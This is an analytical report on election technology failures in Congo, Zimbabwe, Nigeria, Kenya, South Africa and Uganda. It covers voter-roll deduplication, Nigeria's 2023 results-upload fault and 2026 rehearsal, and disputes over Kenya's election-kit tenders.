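Congo's electoral commission, CENI, used facial age estimation to find under-age voters and struck off 912,235 of them. Registration ran from July 2016 to January 2018, and the law admitted anyone who would turn 18 by the end of 2018. In July 2016, that included some 15-year-olds and excluded others a few months younger. Software cannot reliably detect such a small age difference from a photograph. OIF acknowledged that the method had limits and noted that 18- and 19-year-olds were still over-represented afterwards.

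Some of Congo's other errors arose during data entry. CENI had loaded the 2011 register onto its kits to save typing, so an operator could call up the wrong person and attach their details to the voter being registered. More than half of voters proved their identity with an old voter's card, so mistakes in the old register could pass into the new one.

Registering voters again can work better than matching records. Zimbabwe's 2013 roll listed 484 people born in 1900. For 2018, the country required everyone to register again in person, and the new roll listed three people born that year.

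### What outsiders found in Zimbabwe

Zimbabwe's opposition wanted an independent audit of the new roll's biometric data and access to the servers. Kubatana's *Zimbabwe 2018 Elections Biometric Voters Roll Analysis* (2018) says the electoral commission refused both but sold copies of the roll to the public. Team Pachedu, a volunteer group that included programmers and statisticians, compared the new roll with those of 2008 and 2013 to look for "ghost voters", meaning people who appeared twice or in suspicious circumstances.

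Team Pachedu's *Ghost Voters?* (2018) focused on national identity numbers. Each number includes a check letter, which depends on the remainder when the digits are divided by 23, so a clerk who mistypes one digit will end up with the wrong letter. In one voter's number, a 6 had become an 8 since the earlier rolls, and the letter had changed correctly from H to K. The group ruled out a typing error and said that only the Registrar General's office could explain the change. The suspicion is reasonable, but a replacement card with a new number would produce the same change.

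The group also found pairs of voters with almost identical numbers, and in virtually every pair only one person appeared on the earlier rolls. Chance explains some of this. The *Final Report of the 2018 Voters' Roll Audit* by the Zimbabwe Election Support Network, a coalition of 36 civil society organisations, found that 43% of registrants were new. The chance that exactly one person in a random pair is new is therefore 2 × 0.43 × 0.57, or about half. The observed share is well above that, so the pattern needs an explanation. Forgery could produce it, but so could an office that gave new registrants numbers already in use, just as easily.

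The number of ghost voters found on Zimbabwe's roll depended on which irregularities analysts counted. Team Pachedu (2018) flagged more than 40,000 entries and kept 10,182 as "statistically impossible". *Ghost Voters?* flagged 403,107, but its inconsistencies included a change of spelling from "Getrude" to "Gertrude". Nehanda Radio's *ZEC voters roll haunted by ghosts* (2018) reported more than 250,000 duplicated, invalid, improbable or incorrect records, including 8,000 men listed as women. Mhlanga (2018), in *250 000 ghost voters on roll*, called a similar number ghost voters. The Citizen's *Vote tampering report implies 900,000 ghost voters in Zim election* gave the highest figure.

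The Zimbabwe Election Support Network applied stricter tests. In a preliminary roll of 5.68 million, it found 81 records that shared an identity number with another record and 4,693 that shared a full name, sex and date of birth. When it sent people to find a sample of voters, 8.3% were unknown at their listed address. These aren't necessarily ghost voters, because people move house, and neighbours often know a married woman by her husband's surname while the roll has her maiden name.

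Auditors' software makes mistakes too. The network counted 65,536 voters with duplicate names in the final roll, which is exactly the maximum number of rows in an old Excel worksheet. The spreadsheet probably reached that limit and left some duplicates uncounted.

Its figures also contain an error in birth dates. The network noticed that 1,021,227 voters had birthdays on either Christmas Day or one of the twelve dates on which the day and month are the same number, such as 2 February. It suspected that their official documents were wrong. But when it left out one province, the total fell by 644,974, exactly the number of registrants in Mashonaland West. So every voter in that province was listed with such a birthday. A program that wrote the month in place of the day would produce this error. Team Pachedu's copy of the roll gives ordinary birthdays for voters in the same province, so the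 fault was probably in one file and not in the commission's database. A search of that file for duplicates by name and birth date would make many different people look like the same person.

None of these analysts could determine whether a suspicious entry was a real person. Team Pachedu acknowledged that only the commission's fingerprint system could do so. In 2022, allAfrica reports, the group found more than 2,000 voters on a leaked roll with identity numbers issued decades before they were born. Even the fingerprint system's deduplication would pass these entries if each had a different set of fingerprints.

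### Who sees the deletions?

Outsiders can use a published roll to look for duplicates that the software missed. The roll is much less helpful for finding people the software wrongly removed, because they are no longer on it. The Zimbabwe Election Support Network looked for such omissions by interviewing 1,518 people and checking their details against the roll. If the commission had wrongly deleted one voter in a thousand, the sample would contain only one or two of those voters. A list of deletions, with a reason for each, would be far more useful for finding wrongful removals.

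Congo gave OIF's auditors unusually good access in 2018. They saw both the raw and cleaned files, and worked with a committee that included five opposition representatives. Yet they reported neither the matching threshold nor the number of matches that reviewers overturned. In Somaliland, by contrast, anyone can read how reviewers judged the 40 pairs they examined, of which they rejected 33.

OIF could isolate only 755 requests for corrections or appeals in Congo, from 11 provinces, and CENI knew of no case that had reached a court. These low counts are weak evidence that the deletions were right, because CENI had not yet posted the provisional lists where people could have checked for their names. The auditors urged it to set a date for posting them.

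Other Congolese registers have been harder to check. In 2011 the supplier Zetes found that duplicates exceeded 12% of voters in several provinces and suspected deliberate manipulation, but the government refused to release Zetes's report or allow an audit, according to the British newspaper The Independent. In 2023 CENI deleted 3.3 million records, and The Carter Center (2023) heard doubts about the quality and transparency of that work. An external team audited the 2023 register, but Daily Maverick (2023) reports that a South African member had to deny being a personal associate of CENI's president.

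Zimbabwean law let the commission delete a duplicate without telling the voter before or after. The voter could appeal to a magistrate. The commission released the final electronic roll on 25 July 2018, five days before the election.

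## What goes wrong between the polling station and the announced result?

Mistakes in the register affect who can vote, but after the polls close, the count itself can go wrong as results are sent from thousands of polling stations to the capital for a single announcement. The failure of the results transmission system in Nigeria's presidential election of 25 February 2023 is known in unusual detail because INEC eventually described what its software had done.

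Nigerians voted that day for a president, senators and members of the House of Representatives. INEC had built a public website, the INEC Result Viewing Portal (IReV), to show a photograph of each polling unit's result forms as soon as officials completed them. The presiding officer was to photograph the forms with the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS), the biometric kit that had verified the voters. Uploading began at about 4 p.m. The Senate and House forms went through, but the presidential forms did not.

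### The contest that belonged to no state

INEC explains that its database contained 470 "election types": 360 House seats, 109 Senate seats and the presidency. The database linked every House and Senate seat to a state or to the Federal Capital Territory, and the software stored the photographs in folders arranged by state. When a form for a Senate seat in Kano arrived, the software looked up the seat's state and created a folder for Kano. The presidential contest covers the whole country, so the database did not link it to any state. The software therefore could not create a folder and returned a server error.

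The mistake was small. Although the presidential election is nationwide, every polling unit is in a state, so the software could have filed each presidential form under its polling unit's state.

INEC's engineers wrote an emergency fix, and by INEC's account the first presidential form was uploaded at 8:55 p.m., almost five hours after the first failures. After the fix, the backlog of failed forms queued on the kits slowed the system down. The kits also had to be switched on and connected to the internet to send forms, but some presiding officers had already switched theirs off and left. INEC had to contact them and ask them to turn the kits back on.

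European Union observers found that only 20% of the presidential forms were online by noon the next day. At that pace, about 35,000 forms in 15 hours, the 167,443 forms that eventually appeared would have taken three days to upload. INEC's report says only that some results came in the next day. TheCable's *‘HTTP server error’*, an article on that report, says it took nearly a week for a substantial number to appear, which fits the observers' figure better. INEC declared Bola Tinubu the winner on 1 March, before many of the forms were online. In the end, 9,403 of the 176,846 polling units had no presidential form on the portal. Units with no registered voters account for only 240 of these.

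None of this stopped the count, because officials collated the results on paper. They carried the forms to ward centres, and the totals went up through local government areas and states to Abuja. INEC argues that the fault did not affect the election's credibility, since party agents also had copies of the forms and officials had posted the results at the polling units.

This is a reasonable defence of the count, but it undervalues the portal. A party that relies on its agents' copies needs an agent at every polling unit and a way to collect the copies. If the portal had worked, anybody could have compared the forms with the totals during collation, while officials could still correct a wrong figure.

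In Rivers State, the official result gave Tinubu 231,591 votes and Peter Obi of the Labour Party 175,071. Media and civil society groups later added up the forms on the portal and concluded, according to TheCable, that Obi had won the state. They found no other state with a major discrepancy, and Obi trailed by more than two million votes nationally, so correcting Rivers would not have changed the national winner. The server error can't explain this discrepancy. If the groups added correctly, the figures changed during collation, and the late uploads made the change harder to catch.

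### What 106 smaller elections had not tested

INEC had used the portal since August 2020, first in a by-election in Nasarawa State and then in 105 other elections, including those for the governors of Anambra, Ekiti and Osun. Each took place within a single state or the capital territory, so the software always found a state to file the forms under, and more elections of this kind would not have tested what happened when it couldn't find one.

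The smaller elections were also a poor test of volume. In an election for governor, Anambra's 5,720 polling units upload one form each. On 25 February 2023, about 176,600 polling units had three forms each to upload, or roughly 530,000 in all, more than 90 times as many.

Three weeks before the vote, INEC held a national rehearsal in 436 polling units and found that the kits could verify voters in 20 to 30 seconds. INEC's account of the exercise is about verification. The rehearsal can't have included a successful upload of a presidential form with the software as it then stood, because the folder fault would have appeared the first time anybody tried one, even from a single kit in an office.

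This makes it hard to accept INEC's conclusion that the failure came from "inherent complexity" that was difficult to anticipate. The missing folder was not difficult to anticipate, although the slow queue perhaps was, since it arose only because the first fault had held back thousands of forms.

State elections since 2023 have the same limitation as evidence. Channels TV's *Anambra Poll* (2025) reports that 98% of polling-unit results were online by 8 p.m. on the day of Anambra's governorship election in November 2025. Voice of Nigeria (2026) reports that INEC's chairman, Joash Amupitan, praised "seamless transmission" after Osun's election in August 2026 and called it the standard for 2027. These good results suggest that the kits and the portal work in ordinary conditions, but state elections can't show that the system is ready for a presidential one.

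### A year's wait for the explanation

INEC cited a technical glitch soon after the vote but did not publish its account of the folders and the 470 election types until the first anniversary of the election. Leadership's *Finally, INEC Opens Up On Why 2023 Presidential Election Results Weren’t Uploaded* reports that opposition parties dismissed the glitch explanation as an excuse and alleged foul play in favour of the ruling party.

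Their suspicion was understandable. The same official, with the same kit and connection, could upload two forms but not the third, which was for the contest that mattered most. Someone trying to hide the presidential results would have produced the same pattern. INEC's explanation accounts for it well, since the fault could affect only the presidential contest, the one contest not tied to a state. If INEC had published the explanation that week, programmers outside the commission could have questioned it, and the parties could have asked for the server's error log. INEC published it four months after the Supreme Court had upheld the result.

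The only support for this explanation is still INEC's own word. TheCable's *74 deaths, misuse of social media* reports that the European Union's observers criticised INEC for keeping the kits' software specifications and test results from the public. NDR's *EU Election Mission Faults 2023 Elections on Transparency, Makes Six Reform Recommendations* quotes the observers' conclusion that the presidential poll severely damaged trust in INEC and that the state elections afterwards did not restore it. INEC had reasons to say little while facing a lawsuit, but its silence probably harmed it more than disclosing the embarrassing truth would have.

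At an event in November 2026, INEC's director of publicity, Victoria Eta-Messi, said that the volume of data from a presidential election had contributed to the failure, allAfrica reports. In INEC's own report, however, volume explains only why uploads were slow after 8:55 p.m., not why none succeeded before then. At the same event, a lawyer, Inibehe Effiong, complained that INEC had taken too long to explain itself and said he did not accept that the lack of a nationwide test was the reason for the failure.

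The right test depends on which explanation is correct. INEC needs to rehearse with a very large number of forms if volume was the problem, or try every type of contest at least once if the problem was the missing folder.

### The rehearsal of November 2026

INEC chose the large rehearsal and held it on 28 November 2026. Officials verified volunteers, gave them dummy ballots with invented party names, counted the votes and uploaded the results. INEC had picked 17,676 polling units for the trial, two in each of the country's 8,838 registration areas, or wards.

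The test covered 40 times as many polling units as the 2023 rehearsal, but the load was still far below that of a full election. The opposition African Democratic Congress (ADC), which also disputes the images' metadata, says it examined 37,712 of the forms on the portal, about two per polling unit and 7% of what a real presidential election day would produce. It also isn't clear whether INEC set up the test as a national contest, belonging to no state. TheNigeriaLawyer reported that Amupitan had promised a mock presidential exercise. If the test followed that plan, it covered the special case that failed in 2023.

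Few voters came. Itua (2026), in *2027*, a round-up of reports from around the country, found that only eight of 736 registered voters had taken part at one polling unit in Kano, and that many people had not known about the exercise. The low turnout made the exercise a weak test of queues, but it affected the test of uploading less, because a polling unit sends the same number of forms however many people vote.

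Yiaga Africa's observers, who watched 300 of the polling units, judged that the kits had worked well overall, and Itua's correspondents mostly agreed. But Yiaga Africa also found kits that could not scan and upload a result form despite repeated attempts, as Eboesomi (2026), in *2027*, reports. allAfrica lists several other findings:

- Some presiding officers connected their kits through their own mobile phones, which Yiaga Africa considered a security risk.
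- The portal needed stronger controls to stop officials uploading results before 2:30 p.m., when voting was due to end.
- The average processing time was one to two minutes in 68% of the polling units and three to five minutes in another 27%.

The processing times are much longer than the 20 to 30 seconds INEC measured in 2023. At one minute per voter, a kit can process 360 people in a six-hour polling day, and at two minutes it can process 180. Under INEC's new limit of 850 registered voters per kit, a turnout of 27%, as in 2023, would mean about 230 voters at each kit. So a kit at the slow end of the most common range would still have a queue at closing time, and officials can't start counting until the queue has gone. Some of the delay may be due to officials being unfamiliar with the kits, and they should be faster by January.

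The most worrying finding needed no observers. Yiaga Africa compared the portal's list of places with INEC's official one:

| | Official list | Portal's list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling units | 177,299 | 176,846 | 453 |
| Registration areas | 8,838 | 8,791 | 47 |

The portal lists exactly as many polling units as Nigeria had in 2023. The most likely explanation is that INEC has created polling units since then and nobody has added them to the portal. That can't fully explain the gaps, because Nigeria already had 8,809 registration areas in 2023, 18 more than the portal now lists. The gaps are also only differences between totals, so if the portal still includes some polling units that INEC has closed, more than 453 are missing.

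The missing polling units make up about a quarter of one percent of the country's total, and INEC has time to correct the list. If it doesn't, the software would have nowhere to put the result forms from those units, much as it had nowhere to put presidential forms in 2023. Yiaga Africa warned that INEC might be unable to receive or publish these results. The ADC gave INEC 14 days to publish a reconciled register and allow independent verification of its technology, according to *2027* (Dunamis, 2026).

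### The new electronic result sheet

The rehearsal was also the first national trial of an electronic result sheet, which INEC calls Form eEC8A. Officials still count by hand and fill in the paper form, then type the same figures into the kit. The software checks the figures before it allows an upload. Eta-Messi said that some officials had previously uploaded pictures that were "far from being an election result", and that the sheet would block honest mistakes and mischief.

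According to THISDAY's *2027* (2026), the software blocks an upload if the total votes exceed the number of voters the kit has verified, or if the parties' scores don't add up to the total valid votes. Without a network, the kit encrypts and stores the result, then sends it once the presiding officer reaches an area with coverage. The paper form still goes to the collation centre under escort.

Eta-Messi also said that the sheet would block figures that differ from those on the paper form. The two rules alone can't do this, because they only test whether the typed figures are consistent with one another and with the kit's own tally. Imagine a polling unit where 300 people have voted:

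| What happens | Do the two rules block the upload? |
|---|---|
| The official types 1,200 instead of 120 for one party | Yes |
| The official swaps the scores of two parties | No |
| The paper form contains an adding mistake, which the official copies faithfully | Yes |
| The kit has recorded only 280 of the 300 voters | Yes, although the count is correct |

The second row is the dangerous one, because a competent cheat will make sure that the figures add up. To catch a swap, a person or a program has to read the paper form. An Arizona State University account of INEC's plans for AI describes a check that compares the result on the paper form with the figure submitted to the portal. This would catch swaps, but software that reads handwriting also makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejected an illustrative 1% of forms, it would delay about 5,300 of them on a presidential election day.

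In the third and fourth rows, the sheet blocks an honest official. Eta-Messi says officials can review their entries and correct genuine mistakes before trying again. This works for a typing error, but an adding mistake on paper is harder to fix because the party agents have already signed the form and the official would have to correct it in front of them. If the kit's tally is wrong, the official has nothing to correct. When allAfrica raised the issue on 1 December 2026, it was still unclear what a presiding officer should do if the system rejects a form.

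The votes would not necessarily be lost, because Nigeria's 2026 electoral law lets the paper form stand in when electronic transmission fails. But the public would be unable to see the form at just those polling units where the figures didn't add up. Even an honest official, late in the day with a crowd waiting, might be tempted to change a number until the software accepts it, because that is the quickest way past a blocked screen. The portal would then show a consistent but false figure that differs from the one on paper.

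A better design would upload the photograph even when the figures are inconsistent, and publish a warning beside it. The software would still catch typing errors, and anyone could inspect the inconsistent forms, which most need checking. The argument for blocking the upload is that an impossible result on an official website may cause an uproar before anyone can explain it. That risk is real, but missing forms also caused an uproar in Nigeria in 2023.

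### Kenya in 2013 and South Africa in 2024

Kenya's general election of 4 March 2013 had problems at the start and end of polling day. In the morning, the devices meant to identify voters failed at many polling stations. Some ran out of power in buildings without electricity, and others rejected the operators' passwords. Officials used the printed register instead.

In the evening, presiding officers were to send provisional totals to Nairobi from mobile phones, and screens at the national centre would show the running count. The first results arrived quickly, but then the flow slowed and the system broke down. The IEBC told returning officers to bring their paper forms to the capital, and it announced the result on 9 March.

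Before the breakdown, the screens had also shown more than 300,000 rejected ballots, a puzzling number with much of the count still to come. The IEBC said a programming error had multiplied the figure by eight. The final national total of rejected ballots was 108,975.

This was potentially a serious mistake. A candidate needed more than half the vote to avoid a second round, and the IEBC counted rejected ballots in the total. Uhuru Kenyatta had 6,173,433 of 12,330,028 votes, or 50.07%, which was about 8,400 more than half. With eight times as many rejected ballots, Kenyatta's share would have been only 47%, and Kenya would have faced a run-off. Officials prevented that by recounting the rejected ballots from the paper forms. But the error on the screens had already given each side a reason to doubt the other figures.

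South Africa's failure was milder. The results screens at the national centre went blank for about two hours on the morning of 31 May 2024, two days after the general election, while the African National Congress was losing its majority for the first time. The electoral commission said the same day that data had stopped copying properly between its data centres, but that the stored results were intact.

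People could check whether the outage had changed the results. At each voting station, officials had written the count on a paper results slip, which party agents signed. Staff then entered the figures into the system, auditors checked the entries, and the commission scanned the slips. The screens only displayed what was already in the database. A party that had noted its totals before the outage could compare them with the totals afterwards.

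Former president Jacob Zuma's party, uMkhonto weSizwe, alleged rigging anyway. Good records and a prompt explanation will not satisfy every losing party, but they let everyone else judge whether such an allegation has any basis. Nigerians could not easily do that in the first days after their own election.

### The causes that recur

Four causes account for most of these failures, and some are much cheaper to deal with than others:

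| Cause | Where it appeared | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Untested scale | Kenya's results system in 2013, Nigeria's backlog in 2023 | A trial with a full day's forms, many of them sent at once |
| Untested special case | Nigeria's presidential contest in 2023 | One trial upload for every type of contest |
| Mismatched reference data | The portal's list of polling units in 2026 | An automatic comparison of the two lists |
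| No public explanation at the time | Nigeria in 2023 | A technical statement within days, which outsiders can check |

Kenya's multiplied ballots don't fit neatly under any of these, though a trial count with known totals would have revealed the error.

Only the first remedy is expensive. Engineers can do much of that work without officials in the field, by sending half a million copied forms to a server from an office. A field rehearsal is still necessary to find dead batteries, weak networks and people who have forgotten their passwords.

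Mismatched reference data can affect paper as well. ICIR's *Ekiti Poll* reports that when Ekiti State elected a governor in June 2026, Yiaga Africa found that the result forms had room for 15 parties while the ballot papers listed 19. Trust Radio's *#EkitiDecides2026* (2026) adds that INEC's final list of candidates had 14. An official who found a vote for one of the extra parties had no line to record it on. Two clerks comparing the ballot paper with the form could have spotted the difference in a minute, before INEC sent either to the printer.

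## Who answers when a supplier's system fails?

A badly printed result form is the election commission's mistake, but responsibility is harder to place when the commission bought the faulty system from a company. The commission writes a specification, invites bids and signs a contract. The company delivers the equipment, which thousands of temporary officials operate with data the commission has loaded. If something goes wrong, the commission can blame the product and the company can blame the operators, and both may be partly right.

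Kenya is a good place to follow this chain because it has made such a purchase three times in ten years and seems to have chosen a different company each time.

### Whose duty was it?

The IEBC's *Elections (Technology) Regulations, 2017* cover most of the steps. The version that applied to the 2017 and 2022 elections required the commission to analyse its needs before buying technology, then test it end to end and invite interested parties to watch. The commission also had to hire a reputable firm to certify the system and audit it every year. If a device failed at a polling station, the presiding officer had to try it again and write an incident report for the party agents to sign. The head of IT then had to investigate.

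Nearly all of these duties fell on the commission. The regulations required telecoms companies to keep their networks secure and traceable, but mentioned the makers of election technology only as trainers. Like everyone else, the makers also had to cooperate with the commission and tell it immediately about any fault or weakness they became aware of. Any further duties depended on the supplier's contract, which voters and candidates are not party to and usually can't read. Even the auditors reported to the commission, and the regulations did not require it to publish their findings.

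There is a good case for holding the electoral commission responsible when a supplier's system fails, since voters need one body to hold to account and the commission chose the supplier. But this works only if the commission can get answers from the supplier, and Kenya's commission was often in a weak position to demand them.

### A direct award and a secrecy claim

The Standard's *IEBC finally single sources for disputed tender to beat deadline* reports that in 2017 the commission, running out of time before the August election, gave the contract directly to the French company Safran Identity and Security. As Morpho, the company had supplied Kenya's registration kits for 2013. It became OT-Morpho later in 2017 and is now called IDEMIA. A company with no rival has little reason to accept demanding terms when it knows the buyer can't postpone the election.

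Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the 2017 presidential election. In 2019 the National Assembly tried to bar IDEMIA, which had supplied the results system, from Kenyan government contracts for ten years, mainly because it had not registered as a company in Kenya. MPs could check that in a company register, but it had no bearing on whether the system had worked.

The IEBC held a competitive tender for the 2022 election. Smartmatic, an international election technology company, beat four other bidders to a contract worth 4 billion shillings, according to The Standard. The High Court did not rule on two petitions against the award until 16 May 2022 (Kenya Law, 2022), less than three months before the election.

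Radio Generation reports that Smartmatic supplied 14,100 new kits and that the commission said more than 41,000 older ones still worked. Keeping the old kits saved money but made it harder to determine who was responsible for a failure. If an old kit failed to send a result, the fault could lie in the ageing hardware, the new software or how the two worked together.

After the election, petitioners asked for a long list of records. A document from the Supreme Court of Kenya shows that it included:

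- the number and location of the servers, their firewalls and the software they ran
- the password policy, and who held the administrators' passwords
- certificates from penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in

Smartmatic objected that opening the servers would infringe its intellectual property. This is a reasonable objection to giving a competitor its source code, and Kenya had already partly accepted it by making access to proprietary code subject to industrial property law in its regulations. But it is a poor reason to withhold the password policy or the list of administrators, which record how the commission ran its own system. Publishing the firewall settings could help an attacker, but a court can deal with that by letting experts inspect them under supervision. The Supreme Court ordered limited scrutiny.

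### The tender for 2027

The IEBC now says that up to 45,352 kits need replacing before the election of 10 August 2027. It advertised the new tender on 11 August 2026. Three days later a Kenyan company, Galadirel Investments, challenged the tender before the Public Procurement Administrative Review Board, a tribunal for government purchasing.

Nation reports that bidders had to have held an election technology contract worth at least US$50 million between 2021 and 2025, and to have supplied at least 50,000 devices to a single client. Galadirel argued that the IEBC had modelled these requirements on the South Korean company Miru Systems. The commission denied this and said it demanded the best because Kenyan elections are "emotive".

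Miru clears both thresholds easily. Inquirer's *Comelec awards vote counting machine contract to Miru Systems* reports that a joint venture including Miru won a contract in the Philippines in February 2024 for 110,000 vote-counting machines, worth 18.8 billion pesos (roughly US$335 million). But the thresholds also fit Kenya's own order. Citizen Digital's *IEBC opens tenders for KIEMS kits, ballot papers and 2027 voter register* reports a plan to replace over 45,000 kits and buy about 5,000 spares, or about 50,000 in total. It is sensible to want a supplier that has handled an order of that size.

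The requirements were still an odd test of competence. Smartmatic's contract for Kenya's previous election, for 14,100 kits at 4 billion shillings, would have been too small in both quantity and price. A contract for counting machines apparently qualified, although Kenya counts votes by hand and wanted devices to register voters, identify them and send results.

The tribunal ruled in early September that Galadirel had not proved the tailoring, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports. It also found the documents unclear about technical standards, scoring, the award of the contract, and who would own the hardware and technology, and ordered the IEBC to correct and republish them. Ownership matters most here, because leaving it unclear could lead to the same argument over secrecy as in 2022.

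By then the commission had also admitted that it had asked for performance security of 20% of the contract price, when the legal maximum is 10% (Walter, 2026, *IEBC admits error in new election system tender*). Performance security is a guarantee that the buyer can claim if the supplier fails to deliver.

The IEBC reissued the tender on 17 September and received six bids. In early December, Kenyan media reported that Miru had won. On 3 December the commission said that the process had reached the award-letter stage, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Poll Body Nears Kit Contract Award* (2026). Thiong’o's *IEBC under pressure as opposition, civil society challenge Miru Systems tender* reports that the commission's chair, Erastus Ethekon, told senators it was too early to talk about any one company while the tender was unfinished and open to a 14-day review. Gachane's *IEBC commissioners divided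 as Miru Systems wins election technology tender* reports that Ethekon also called a meeting to explain how the commission had selected Miru, but that too few commissioners came for it to go ahead.

The People's Coalition on Electoral Reforms, led by former Chief Justice David Maraga, announced on 3 December that it would go to court to overturn the award. It also asked the IEBC not to sign a contract, so presumably none had been signed. Kagonye reports in *Case seeks to block IEBC's Sh14bn Miru Systems tender* that at least one other suit was already seeking a fresh tender. By 7 December, allAfrica reports, the opposition leader Rigathi Gachagua was promising nationwide demonstrations, while the IEBC maintained that it had done its due diligence.

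### Fourteen billion shillings or 1.12 billion?

Maraga's coalition has also asked the commission to explain the price. It says Miru reportedly bid 14 billion shillings, but the award notices show 1.12 billion, according to allAfrica. Diarra (2026), in *Kenya Election Tender Bids Range to US$172M*, gives the lowest and highest of the six bids in dollars. At about 130 shillings to the dollar, the figures compare like this:

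| Reported figure | Billion shillings |
|---|---|
| Highest of the six bids (US$171.8 million) | 22.3 |
| Miru's bid | 14 |
| Bids from Smartmatic and Laxton | about 10.37 |
| Lowest of the six bids (US$11.5 million) | 1.5 |
| Award notices | 1.12 |

The 14 billion figure falls within the range of the bids. The 1.12 billion figure is below the lowest bid, so it is unlikely to be the full price of any of them. The gap could have an innocent explanation. The IEBC has described the deal as a framework contract, in which the buyer agrees terms first and places orders later, so the notices might cover only part of the purchase. Someone may also have made a typing error. The price remains in dispute until the commission explains the gap.

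Choosing a bid of 14 billion over one of about 10 billion isn't improper in itself, because the cheaper bidders may have failed a technical requirement. The IEBC's lawyers had told the tribunal that a bidder must meet every requirement to win. The coalition alleges that the commission disqualified rivals irregularly, and it wants the evaluation minutes published. Those minutes should show the reasons the commission recorded.

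### Miru in Congo, and Uganda's unnamed supplier

Much of the opposition to Miru rests on its record in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which used the company's voting machines in 2018 and 2023. *Miru Systems* (Gachane, 2026) describes how, before the 2018 election, experts working with The Sentry studied published photographs of Miru's prototypes and warned that someone might be able to manipulate results or find out how people had voted. The experts also thought the machines resembled equipment intended for Argentina, where researchers had earlier found that security keys for sending results were publicly available online.

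A Miru executive replied that the concerns were "not real" because the author had relied only on pictures. That criticism is fair, since photographs can't show whether two machines run the same software, but it doesn't show that the machines were secure. An independent test would have been better evidence for either side.

In 2023 many Congolese voters had cards that were too smudged to read, and a week before the election the government announced that people could vote without them. Three observer missions said that problems with the cards and the voter roll, and a failure to count ballots from thousands of polling stations, had severely damaged confidence. Campaigners demanded accountability for any shortcomings in Miru's products.

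It is hard to tell from the record how much of this was Miru's fault. A card may smudge because of a bad printer or poor storage, and ballots may go uncounted because a machine failed or because nobody collected them. Miru describes its technology as tested and proven, but its reply to The Sentry does not cover these later problems. They give Kenya good reason to ask Congo's commission for its fault reports.

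Iraq is a clearer example of a buyer ignoring a warning. The country's audit board said it had reported that Miru's counting machines were unsuitable and easy to tamper with, and that the election commission failed to respond. Iraq used the machines in May 2018, and allegations of fraud led to a manual recount in some areas.

In Uganda's public debate over the log-in failures of January 2026, the company that supplied the kits has received little attention. President Museveni blamed commission staff, and a minister blamed the software. Neither the government nor the commission appears to have announced a penalty against the supplier, or a finding that would justify one. Without a published inquiry, the company can't be cleared or made to pay. It may owe nothing if headquarters sent the operators' details late, but a great deal if its own technicians left trial log-ins on the kits.

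### Patronage or poor management?

Acheampong's 2025 study attributes much of the trouble to politics, because leaders can steer contracts to their allies and commissions come to depend on foreign suppliers. Kenya's experience fits the point about dependence well. Its 2013 supplier got the 2017 contract without competition. In budget hearings for the 2027 election, commissioner Francis Aduol warned MPs about combining old and new systems. Changing suppliers may therefore mean replacing tens of thousands of kits, although kits from 2017 would be old by 2027 anyway.

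The evidence for patronage in the current tender is weaker. Maraga's coalition alleges outside interference and undisclosed meetings between company representatives and officials. Gachagua alleges a plot by President William Ruto to rig the election, but he is campaigning against Ruto. The tribunal considered the claim of tailoring in September, before anyone had bid under the new documents, so its decision can't show whether the later evaluation was fair.

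The fault may instead lie with commissions that buy late, change their specifications and run the equipment badly. allAfrica reports that in 2026 the IEBC started buying once the new financial year's budget provided the money, so the Treasury may share the blame for the timing. The commission then asked for an unlawful guarantee and published documents that a tribunal made it rewrite. It reissued the tender more than a month after first advertising it, and the coalition says companies then had only 15 days to bid. Nigeria's missing folder in 2023 and the late log-in data that Museveni described in Uganda also came from the commissions' side.

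The evidence for poor management is firmer than the evidence for patronage, because much of it comes from the IEBC's own admission and the tribunal's findings. That doesn't rule out patronage, which people take care to hide and which can produce similar signs. A rushed tender may result from disorganisation, but it also suits anyone who wants to favour a company that knew it was coming. Dated drafts of the specification, naming those who asked for changes, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

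Delays can also make an election commission dependent on one supplier. Gitonga reports in *Muturi warns IEBC against shortcuts in Sh22.3bn election technology tender* that after six companies had bid in November, the former attorney general Justin Muturi warned the IEBC against buying directly from one supplier. If court cases now use up the remaining eight months, the commission may be tempted to buy directly, as it did in 2017.

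### Which contract terms would have helped?

Maraga's coalition wants the supplier to place its full source code in escrow in Kenya, where a third party would keep a copy and release it on agreed terms. It also wants interested parties to be able to audit the code from the start of the project. This arrangement would have let experts read Smartmatic's code in 2022 without first negotiating with the company. They would also have needed to confirm that the servers ran the same version on election night.

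Escrow would have helped much less elsewhere. In Nigeria, INEC's engineers wrote the portal's emergency fix themselves, so they could already change its software. The commission didn't disclose enough, but no supplier was preventing it from doing so. In Uganda, the important evidence is probably in the log-in data and setup records, which aren't part of the source code.

A right to audit the system, which the supplier could not refuse by citing trade secrecy, would have been more useful in Kenya. The Supreme Court has only 14 days to decide a presidential petition, and an argument over access can take up most of that time. The contract could settle beforehand who may inspect the servers and logs, how quickly, and under what duty of confidentiality. Some suppliers might charge more or decline to bid. A commission should be willing to pay something for this right, since it will otherwise have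 to defend a result without the evidence it needs.

An acceptance test is a set of agreed trials that a system must pass before the buyer will take or pay for it. A test at full scale, with every type of contest included, would have caught Nigeria's fault and perhaps Kenya's in 2013. In Uganda, the supplier could have passed an acceptance test with a few test users, because loading the real log-ins was the commission's job. The test therefore has to include the commission's part of the work.

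Testing also has to come early. A buyer that finds a serious fault six months before an election can reject the system, but three weeks before, it can only ask the supplier to fix the fault quickly. Kenya's regulations already required end-to-end testing before deployment, but set no minimum number of months between testing and deployment.

Financial penalties have the same problem and are also limited in size. The performance security on Kenya's new contract is 10% of the price, which would be 1.4 billion shillings if the price is 14 billion, or 112 million if it is 1.12 billion. The commission expects to spend about 61.7 billion on the whole election, so even the larger sum would cover little of the cost of repeating it.

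The commission would also have to prove that the supplier was at fault, which Uganda apparently hasn't managed to do. A supplier threatened with a large penalty may be less willing to explain what happened. A better clause might impose a separate penalty for failing to hand over complete logs within, say, 48 hours. It would be simple to enforce because nobody would need to establish the cause of the failure.

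Local capacity is the hardest of these remedies to write into a contract. The IEBC requires the winning bidder to meet a 40% local content target through technology transfer and Kenyan suppliers. It says its market research found no Kenyan company that could develop and deliver such a system alone. The coalition complains that the reissued tender excluded joint ventures, which would have been an obvious way for local companies to gain experience. According to allAfrica, an applicant in a case about another IEBC tender similarly argued that the experience and financial requirements conflicted with the local content rule.

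A company could also spend 40% of the money on Kenyan lorries and warehouses without teaching anyone to repair the software. A more useful rule would require the commission's own staff to install, run and restore the system during the acceptance test while the supplier's engineers watch. INEC's engineers had these skills in 2023, but that did not make the commission any quicker to explain the fault.

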